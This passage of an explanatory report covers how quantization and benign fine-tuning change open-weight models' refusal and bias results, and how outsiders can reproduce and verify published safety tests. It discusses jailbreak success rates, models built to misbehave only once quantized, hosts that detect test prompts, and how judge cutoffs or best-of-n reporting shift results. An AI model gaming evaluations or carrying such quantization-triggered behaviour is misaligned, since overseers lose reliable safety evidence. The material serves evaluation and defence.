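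In builds that stored at least 4.0 bits per parameter, the share of answers that rebutted the stereotype stayed between 1.1 points below and 4.4 points above the original model's. In every build at 2.8 bits or below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. Ferrara calculated the bits per parameter from the files themselves, and the two builds labelled "3-bit" actually stored 4.01 and 4.31. No build fell between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so where the decline begins is unknown.

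The heavily compressed models failed in different ways. Qwen often only repeated the opening it had been given. The one-bit model endorsed the stereotype 20 points more often than the original, and most of that rise also appeared in the second judge's ratings. Gemma's endorsements rose by 17 points in one judge's ratings and 5 in the other's.

Refusals changed much less than rebuttals. Ferrara gave several of the builds 150 directly harmful requests. Qwen refused 98% to 100% of them at full precision, 4 bits and 2.79 bits, and so did the one-bit model. Gemma's refusal rate was 5.7 percentage points lower at 2.22 bits than in the original. A test using only such requests would have correctly shown that the one-bit model refuses nearly all of them, but it would not have detected the model's stereotypes.

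These results are reassuring about 4-bit builds of larger models, but they do not contradict Kadadekar's. Ferrara's quantized builds were all GGUF files, the type that held up best in Kadadekar's tests, and the refusal test used no jailbreaks. Large models may be more robust than small ones, or Ferrara may have tested the safer formats. Running jailbreak prompts on AWQ and GPTQ builds of a model this size could show which explanation is right.

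Quantization does not always change a small model's safety results much. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 300 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench to Qwen3 4B and three quantized builds of it. The original complied with 14.67%, an 8-bit build with 13.33%, an AWQ build with 11.00% and a simpler 4-bit build with 19.00%, or 13 more requests than the original. On a separate test of willingness to deceive, however, the simpler 4-bit build's rate was 53.67%, up from 42.67% for the original.

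Compliance rose from 56.67% to 77.56% in the plain 4-bit build of the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. But a repetition check marked 42% of the build's answers as incoherent, and its score on a coding test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%. Many of the answers counted as harmful may have been useless, and an ordinary quality check would have exposed the damage.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, examined how fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers, using versions with 14,624 examples each and no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after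 each of five passes through the data. They then tested the copies with 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

All four combinations complied with substantially more harmful requests after training, and the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the five copies of Llama complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that spread comes from randomness in generating the answers, but the seed had an effect even with that randomness switched off. Two repackagers who use the same data and settings can therefore produce models that differ in safety, so a test of one would not fully cover the other.

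The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Its compliance rose far less, and even fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. This suggests that the unfamiliar answers caused most of the earlier rise in compliance, rather than the training procedure.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow instructions, but their links lead to the versions of Llama and Mistral without that training. Those versions have much less safety training to lose. If the researchers used them, part of the increase could come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

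But other studies support the broader finding. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chat version of Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on Dolly or Alpaca. They also cite a study in which training on school mathematics problems weakened the safety of the same Llama model.

In one exception, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation. Repackagers who fine-tune downloaded weights don't get this protection unless they add it themselves.

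Higher compliance also overstates the increase in harm for some models. One fine-tuned copy of Llama, when asked for insults to use on a relative, produced a vague sentence about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance. A fine-tuned copy of Mistral answered the same request with a list of insults. A small model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to produce very harmful answers, but its refusal rate does not show this.

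### Which results carry over

For an 8-bit build, the original model's refusal rate is a reasonable estimate if the repackager changed nothing else. In the tests by Kadadekar, Kaya, and Agnihotri and colleagues, 8-bit builds' rates of refusing or complying with harmful requests changed by at most about three points. von Rad and colleagues found a larger drop of 7.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B's jailbreak score, but their method also rounds the model's intermediate calculations, and their jailbreak classifier was weak. Answers to individual prompts can differ even when the overall rate is similar, so if the developer found no harmful answers to 520 prompts, an 8-bit build should score close to zero, but not necessarily exactly zero.

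The evidence is thinner for Q6_K and Q5_K_M. Kadadekar found almost no change in refusals, but only in six small models. Ferrara's results for 5-bit and 6-bit builds of larger models add some support, mostly on bias. For these formats, a repackager could cite the developer's result, clearly label it as the developer's, and add a short check.

A 4-bit build needs its own test. Q4_K_M has the best record. It showed no change in Kaya's two affected models, and Kadadekar's judged refusals changed by at most 2.73 points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of six. AWQ and GPTQ builds have a much worse record among small models. The test should include jailbreak attempts as well as direct requests. It should also run the original model on the same prompts to show whether a poor result comes from the compression or was already present in the original.

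Repackagers should test models quantized below 4 bits on longer, open-ended answers as well as refusals. The one-bit model refused nearly every harmful request but endorsed many more stereotypes.

Fine-tuned models always need their own test. A quantized build of a fine-tuned model does too, and the right comparison is the fine-tuned model before quantization. Meta's results for Llama 3.1 8B are out of date for skyuu72's security assistant, which was made by changing that model several times.

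All of this assumes nobody has tampered with the model. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, so a good safety result for an unknown publisher's original model is weak evidence that any quantized copy is safe.

The hypothetical repackager was therefore right to test the 4-bit build instead of relying on the developer's result, and adding jailbreak attempts need not have taken much computing time for a model of that size. Kadadekar's safety evaluation and first round of judging took about 50 GPU hours for all 51 builds, or roughly an hour each.

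## How an outsider reruns a published safety test

An outsider who wants to reproduce the invented card's zero out of 520 has to copy the repackager's test closely enough that a different count is unlikely to come from a difference in method. The outsider first matches the file, then the settings and software, then the prompts, judge and scoring rule. The next steps are to run the test, compare the two sets of answers and publish the logs. It is best to write down the choices of setup and scoring before looking at any answers, because a tester who can switch judges afterwards can often get a count closer to the one they wanted.

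### The same file

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. If the repackager publishes the hash of the file it tested, the outsider can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and check that the two match. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an experiment in writing new abilities directly into a model's weights, spread its final tests over several kinds of graphics card and used this check to confirm that every machine ran a copy of the model with the official SHA-256.

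An outsider who doesn't check the file hashes may test a different build, since two builds can share a label and a repackager may replace a faulty file without renaming it. If the results then differ, nobody can tell whether the first test was wrong or the second tester used a different model. The hashes should also cover the files that hold the chat template and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), because some formats store these separately from the weights.

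### The same settings and software

An outsider first checks the chat template, because a wrong one can spoil every answer, as it did in skyuu72's earlier builds. The system prompt needs the same care, because some templates insert a default one when the tester supplies none. Two testers who both report "no system prompt" may therefore have sent the model different text.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the maximum answer length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a program that searched for set phrases. Earlier researchers had not agreed on a length, so Mazeika and colleagues called comparisons between those researchers' papers "effectively meaningless". HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or word fragments) and uses greedy decoding, which means running the model at temperature 0.

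Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, but the answers can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The order of the additions depends on the graphics card, the software and how many requests the machine is processing at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers. Software that fixes the order of additions can make the answers identical, but only on the same type of hardware with the same model and inference program.

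The outsider should therefore record the inference program, its version and the type of graphics card, and match them where possible. If the hardware has to differ, a small trial can show whether the difference affects the results. *Don't Train It, Write It* compared two types of card before using the second for Qwen models, and found no differences in 300, 400 and 240 predictions on three tests. Small rounding differences are more likely to change long free-form answers, so a trial for a red-team test should use full answers to a few dozen of the test's prompts.

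### The same prompts, judge and scoring rule

The entry "AdvBench, 520 prompts" on the invented card identifies the prompts fairly well, but it doesn't show how many times the repackager sent each one. If a build answers a particular prompt harmfully 1% of the time, 50 attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, compared with 1% for a single attempt.

A rerun needs as exact a description of the judge as of the model. This means the list of phrases if the judge is a phrase-searching program, or the version, instructions and score at which an answer counts as harmful if it is a language model. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three kinds of answer: those that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs on random subjects, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier studies did poorly. An outsider can run the same kind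 of check in an afternoon. The check is worth running even on a judge copied from the repackager, because two testers who share a faulty judge will agree with each other and both be wrong.

If the repackager published the model's answers, the outsider can rescore them before running the model. Suppose the outsider's judge finds four harmful answers among the repackager's 520, but the repackager reported a different number. The difference comes from the judging, so rerunning the model would not resolve it. Rescoring also helps if the repackager's judge was a closed model that its owner has since withdrawn, because the outsider can apply a new judge to both the published answers and those from the rerun.

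### Comparing the answers one by one

Two runs can have nearly the same total and still disagree on many prompts, as Kaya's comparison of 8-bit builds with their originals showed. The outsider should therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt. One way to do this is with a package that connects the test software Inspect to MLflow, a system for tracking experiments. The package has a function that matches the samples in two logs and runs significance tests.

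For paired yes-or-no results, a suitable test is the exact form of McNemar's test. It ignores every prompt on which the two runs agree. Let $b$ be the number of prompts with a harmful answer only in the original run, and $c$ the number with one only in the rerun. If the runs differ only by chance, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the two-sided p-value is

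$$p=\min\left(1,\;2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}\right).$$

The invented card reports no harmful answers, so $b=0$ and the formula reduces to $p=2^{1-c}$ when $c$ is at least 1. The values below are original calculations for this example.

| Harmful answers in the rerun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided p-value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

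At the usual 5% significance level, the outsider needs six harmful answers to reject the hypothesis that the two runs agree. This threshold is the same for a test of 50 prompts or 5,000, because the calculation doesn't use the number of prompts.

The calculation assumes that both runs used the same prompts and scoring rule, with one answer per prompt. It also assumes that the disagreements are independent, which is doubtful for AdvBench because many of its prompts are close variations of one another. Six harmful answers to six versions of one request are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, so the true p-value would be higher than 0.031.

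A rerun with five harmful answers is therefore compatible with an honest card, but it does not confirm that the build is as safe as the card suggests. The test often misses small differences. If the build gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts under the outsider's settings, the chance of seeing six or more harmful answers in 520 prompts is about 42%. At 2%, the chance is about 95%. The outsider should report all five answers so that readers can judge how bad they are.

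The test is also too lenient when both testers used greedy decoding with software that gives identical answers every time. Even one changed answer then means the setups differed, and the outsider should look for the cause before considering chance as an explanation.

### Publishing the logs

Without logs, a third person who wants to know why two counts differ has to rerun the tests. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, writes a log for every run. According to the institute's *Log Files*, the log contains the task, the model, the generation settings, the overall results, and the input, output and score for each sample. It also has a metadata field, where a tester can put the hash of the model file.

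The tester produces the Inspect log and can alter it, so the log alone doesn't prove that the results are genuine. When a user corrects a score after the run, Inspect's editing function keeps the old value and records who made the change and why. But users can also change the log in other ways and write it back to disk, so a log without an edit history could still have been altered. By default, Inspect stores the raw exchange with the model's software only for the first few calls and for errors, so a tester who expects a dispute should turn on full logging.

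Logs can also be a security risk. Inspect can resume an interrupted run from its log, but this executes code that the log names, and the institute advises, "Only retry logs you trust." Someone checking a stranger's result should read the log and set up the test separately.

### What the public toolkits supply

Inspect is software for running tests on models. It works with over 20 model providers and three common programs for running downloaded models, so a tester can run the same test on a local file and a hosted copy. The tester still chooses the test, prompts, judge and settings, so two people who used Inspect may have run entirely different tests.

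HarmBench specifies much more of the test. It supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, and sets out how to turn them into prompts, generate answers and score them. An outsider who runs the standard version therefore needs to ask the repackager fewer questions. However, that version dates from 2024, and its greedy decoding misses harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally at the settings people normally use.

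An outsider can rerun a safety test with the evaluation part of the Safety Gap Toolkit, although the AI safety organisation FAR.AI built the toolkit to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone strips out its refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote that existing question sets such as AdvBench mostly cover common crimes, and they supply 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks instead. A language-model judge called StrongREJECT scores whether the tested model complied.

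The toolkit comes set up for only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, though its evaluations accept any model that works with vLLM, a common inference program. Its removal methods do not work on quantized models, so a tester could measure the invented 4-bit build's refusals but not the effect of removing them. The toolkit uses Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, to judge the general quality of answers. FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, adds that the datasets are small and the toolkit is meant for chat models.

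Petri generates prompts during the test instead of sending a fixed list. The tester supplies short descriptions of scenarios, and an "auditor" model plays out each one with the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write messages, invent tools and their results, set the system prompt, and roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A separate judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. This can reveal problems that no one thought to write a prompt for.

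It also means that no two runs are the same. The auditor reacts to what the tested model writes, so one different word early on can lead to a different conversation, and testers can't compare two Petri runs answer by answer. They have to compare them statistically, by each running every scenario many times and checking whether the difference between their average scores is larger than the spread within each tester's own runs. They would need the same auditor, judge, scenarios and version of Petri. The version matters because Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made tests harder for a model to recognise, and version 3.0 then changed the architecture.

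Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic said people across the industry would be more likely to trust the results if no AI lab controlled the tool. That is sensible for a tool that companies use to compare themselves with competitors. The handover changes who controls the code, but a tester who picks one company's model as auditor or judge still depends on that company.

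### Public and private prompts

An outsider needs the prompts to rerun a test, but publishing them also lets a repackager train on them. AdvBench's 520 harmful requests have been public since 2023, so anyone can fine-tune a model to refuse those requests in particular. An outsider who then reran the test would get no harmful answers and reproduce the published result, but that wouldn't show how the model handles similar requests worded differently. A developer can also train on the prompts accidentally by collecting web text that contains them.

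HarmBench divides its behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning a model or an attack on the 410 or on behaviours with the same meaning. But the test behaviours are public, so the rule depends on good faith.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps its prompts private and says this is to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't reproduce the results. Readers have to trust that Gray Swan chose sensible prompts and scored the answers fairly.

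A tester can partly reconcile keeping prompts private with letting outsiders check the result. One way is to publish a hash of the prompts with the result and release the prompts a year later, so that anyone can confirm they are the originals. Another is to publish a recipe and generate new prompts from it for each test, though this is closer to replication than reproduction. Open weights help because a tester can run the model on its own computers and never show the prompts to the developer, whereas testing a closed model means sending them to the company that trains it.

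### Vouching for a run that others cannot repeat

When nobody else can repeat a run because the prompts are private or the model is too large for most people's hardware, the simplest assurance is a digital signature. The repackager signs the hash of the model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. This protects users better than a hash alone, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. A repackager can sign a test log in the same way.

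A signature shows where a file or log came from, but not whether its contents are true. Song (2026) raises this objection in *FlashProve-Next* to the signed receipts that hosting companies issue for their answers, because the company signing the receipt is the same one the customer is checking for cheating.

Some secure processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement about what ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an area for safety tests. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the encrypted prompts and test code. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, code and prompts. The statement goes into a public log. The prompts can stay secret, which eases the trade-off above.

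In an optional earlier step that is particularly relevant to repackagers, the hardware can quantize the model and sign a statement that a file with one hash is the quantized version of a file with another. A user would then know that the hypothetical 4-bit build came from the named original with no other changes.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. It tested a 4-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the invented model, at 1.84 tokens per second. A full-precision copy on a graphics card ran at 202 tokens per second. At the prototype's speed, 100,000 tokens, or 520 answers of about 190 tokens each, would take 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the graphics card. That is inconvenient for a single test but doesn't rule the method out.

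Newer hardware has removed much of the delay. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA graphics card that has similar protections. The system can certify that fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation were done as claimed, and common operations took less than 11% longer. Users still have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the researchers did not address physical attacks on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust.

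Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip maker. The person running the model produces a mathematical proof that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular output, and checking the proof takes far less work than redoing the computation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to benchmark results. Each result came with a proof tied to a hash of the model's weights, and a user could later use the same hash to check that the model in service was the one tested. The demonstrations used small networks, and the largest kind was a language model with roughly GPT-2's design.

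The method has since reached models that people use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, using a third party's 4-bit version of the weights. Solberg's system, Sable, covers models of about 32 billion parameters. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so proving 520 answers of that length would cost about $33.

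Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a test of this size. A more serious obstacle is that both systems produce proofs about a version of the model rebuilt in whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary inference makes answers vary from run to run. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B, the most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, the scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed within two points of the originals', but little can be inferred about refusals from quality scores. Because the whole-number version is in effect another build, a proof that it gave no harmful answers would be strong evidence about that build but weaker evidence about the file on Hugging Face.

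The systems also differ in how much of an answer they check. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, while Sable checks every token and where the answer stops. A safety test needs the whole answer checked, because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply. Song's FlashProve-Next aims to check the original arithmetic instead of a rebuilt version, but it inspects only random samples of the computation. At its default setting, a provider could do just under half of the computation incorrectly and still pass.

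Attested hardware and proofs don't improve the test itself. A publisher can run 520 easy prompts with a lenient judge and get a valid certificate for the result. It could also run several tests and publish only the best result, unless the rules require it to log every attempt.

### Why a hosted copy is not the file

An outsider without suitable hardware may rerun the test through a hosting company. The result then describes that company's service on that day. Song lists ways a service can differ from the model it advertises, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, quantizing more heavily, shortening the input, using a different system prompt, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. If the outsider finds no harmful answers through a host, the reason might be the host's safety filter rather than the model's weights.

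Before relying on a host, the outsider can compare it with the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and several from the host. They measure the similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If $P$ and $P'$ are two answers from the trusted copy, and $Q$ and $Q'$ two from the host, the distance between the sources is

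$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(P,P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and $D$ is close to zero. To see how large $D$ could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

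In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried it on commercial services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 hosted Llama models differed from Meta's weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test can also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the test prompts. After training Llama 3 8B on computer code, the researchers could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A tester therefore doesn't need harmful prompts to notice that a host has altered the weights.

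Karvonen and colleagues need fewer answers because they compare individual tokens. The host and the tester agree on the random seed, the number that sets the software's random choices. The tester then feeds the host's answer into a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each of the host's tokens scored below the one the copy would have chosen. When both sides run the same model honestly, over 98% of tokens match and the gaps are small. The tester could almost always detect a 4-bit model substituted for the full-precision one within 300 tokens.

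Most hosts do not share their random seeds, but no seed is needed at temperature 0, so an outsider can use the method on any hosted open-weight model today. Gao and colleagues warn that accuracy checks with greedy decoding can miss changes in a model's less likely answers. Comparing the scores of individual tokens catches many alterations that such checks would miss, but at temperature 0 it cannot show whether the host applies the right temperature to ordinary customers' requests.

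An honest host's results can differ from the reference results. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, cutoffs for unlikely words, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. A tester who compares a host with one reference setup will flag some of these choices as a substituted model. Whether the cause is a substituted model or an honest setting matters less for a safety test than for a customer who suspects fraud, because an honest change of system prompt can also alter refusals.

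Passing the test also doesn't prove that a host always serves the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on companies that resell access to closed models, with AdvBench among the prompts, and notes that the test covers only the samples tested. A host could send a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which is hard to detect from a few hundred answers. It could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) guards against this by drawing its questions at the time of the test from an open-ended range of everyday wording. AdvBench's 520 prompts have been public for years, so a host could recognise them. An outsider with access to a large enough computer should therefore test the downloaded file, and describe any result from a host as applying only to that host.

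## What happens when safety tests are run again

Researchers who rerun a safety test usually get a similar total but rarely an identical one. On a test of several hundred prompts, random variation in the model's answers can change the result by two or three percentage points. Larger gaps tend to come from a different judge, a different number of attempts per prompt, or a test that only approximates the original.

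### The same build tested twenty times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, with no jailbreak text added. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

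Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Labels changed less often when the temperature stayed the same and only the seed varied.

| Model | Prompts with changed labels, all 20 answers | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
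| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Most published tests, like the one on the invented card, have only two labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as compliance lowered the share to 17.8%.

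Stability also varied with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. AdvBench's subjects are closer to hacking than to copyright, so the invented card's 520 prompts would probably produce fewer changes than this mixture did.

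Changes in the verdicts on individual prompts also partly cancel out in the total. The highest figure for a single temperature is Llama's 23.6%, or about 207 of the 876 prompts. If each of those 207 answers were an independent coin toss between harmful and harmless, which is about the most variable case possible, two runs would differ by more than 20 harmful answers (2.3 percentage points) only about one time in 20. The total from a single run is therefore more reliable than its verdict on any one prompt.

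### Why labels change at temperature zero

Labels changed at temperature 0 partly because the models' answers changed. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Rounding differences can affect any rerun of a safety test. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines, traces many of them to batches, the groups of requests that inference software processes together. An identical batch can give identical results every time, but a prompt may land in a different batch on the next run. Someone testing a downloaded model can avoid much of this variation by sending prompts one at a time, but a hosting company's customer can't, because other customers' requests run on the same machines.

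The other cause was the judge, which gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 prompts that Qwen 2.5 answered identically all five times. For Llama, this happened on one of 643 such prompts. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. The number could be higher, since this check covers only prompts with five identical answers. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise. Larsen did not run the check on Qwen 3 or Gemma.

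Batching seems to have little effect on overall refusal rates. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect from varying which requests shared a batch, although its test could detect only changes of about 4.7 points or more. The rare answers that did change tended to become less safe.

### How many answers per prompt

Larsen recommends collecting more answers per prompt at higher temperatures: one at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and five at 0.7 and above. For testers who combine answers from several temperatures, Larsen recommends ten.

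These numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B alone. Larsen treated the most common label among all five answers to a prompt as correct, then checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. A single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1, where three answers matched 94.8%. Five answers matched 100% at each temperature because they were the full set, so the experiment can't show whether five answers would give the same label as 50.

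Taking the most common label also hides occasional harmful answers. A prompt with 16 refusals and four harmful answers counts as refused. That label fairly describes the model's usual behaviour, but a user who wants a harmful answer can ask again. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant answer. For half of them, the expected number of attempts to get one was two or fewer. A repackager who collects several answers per prompt should therefore publish all the counts as well as the most common label.

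### One attempt or ten

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both tests measure it accurately. A rate based on one attempt per prompt estimates a different quantity from a best-of-ten rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any of ten attempts produces a harmful answer.

If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is

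$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A hypothetical model receives 100 prompts. It always refuses 80 of them, answers 15 harmfully 10% of the time, and answers the other five harmfully half the time.

| Prompts | Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | Expected successes, one attempt | Expected successes, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 10% | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| All 100 | | 4.0 | 14.8 |

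The same model has an attack success rate of 4% with one attempt and 14.8% with ten. A reader can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the harmful answers are spread across the prompts. A model that always answers four of the 100 prompts harmfully and always refuses the rest would score 4% on both measures.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in an influential jailbreak study. The study reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one against the same Llama 2 model. The new method's result for each prompt was chosen from 392 answers, while the older method had only one answer per prompt.

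They also tested the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B the 160 plain requests from another study, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of them. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the 160 requests, including one about how adult websites sell subscriptions, were also not really harmful.

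An outsider checking the invented card could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the outsider collects ten answers to each of the 520 prompts and finds 15 prompts with at least one harmful answer. If the build answers each of those 15 harmfully 10% of the time, a repackager who tried each prompt once had a 21% chance of seeing no harmful answers, so both parties could have reported their counts honestly and correctly.

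### The same answers, different judges

Two testers who get the same answers from a model can still publish different rates if they use different judges to label those answers. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers, close to the agreement Kadadekar found between two judges in the quantization study.

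Most of that agreement was on obvious refusals. If each judge had assigned labels at random in its usual proportions, the two would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Llama judge labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and the Claude judge 8.3%. At least one judge gave this label to 3,453 answers, but both gave it to only 41% of those.

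*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these disagreements to unstated definitions of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed, five wrote their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let whatever judge they used decide what counted as harm.

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers. These came from Llama 2 and Llama 3, attacked with the 520 AdvBench requests plus adversarial text. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One researcher labelled the answers by hand and got 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

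All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, nearly all of them harmless. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the researcher had labelled harmful. These automated judges were therefore less consistent on harmful answers, which matter most in a safety test.

Two automated judges gave opposite results on which model was easier to attack. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though a gap that size could be chance. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The moderation tool checks only the answer, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

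Some of the disagreements were reasonable. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. A tester could reasonably count this answer when measuring whether the model obeyed, but leave it out when measuring plausible harm.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. A repackager could cut its published rate by more than two-thirds by raising the cutoff, without changing the model, the answers or the judge.

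The choice of judge matters much less when differences are large. Wan and colleagues also tried a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model. All eight judges rated it at least 58 points more successful than the first. The study covers only two models and one set of English prompts, and a different person might have labelled some answers differently.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the published rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate is

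$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. It misses more harmful answers from one model and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%.

For a build that never gives a harmful answer, $\alpha$ is zero and the expected rate is $f$. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfect build will appear to give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. Someone should therefore read any answers the judge flags in a rerun of the invented card's test before disputing the card.

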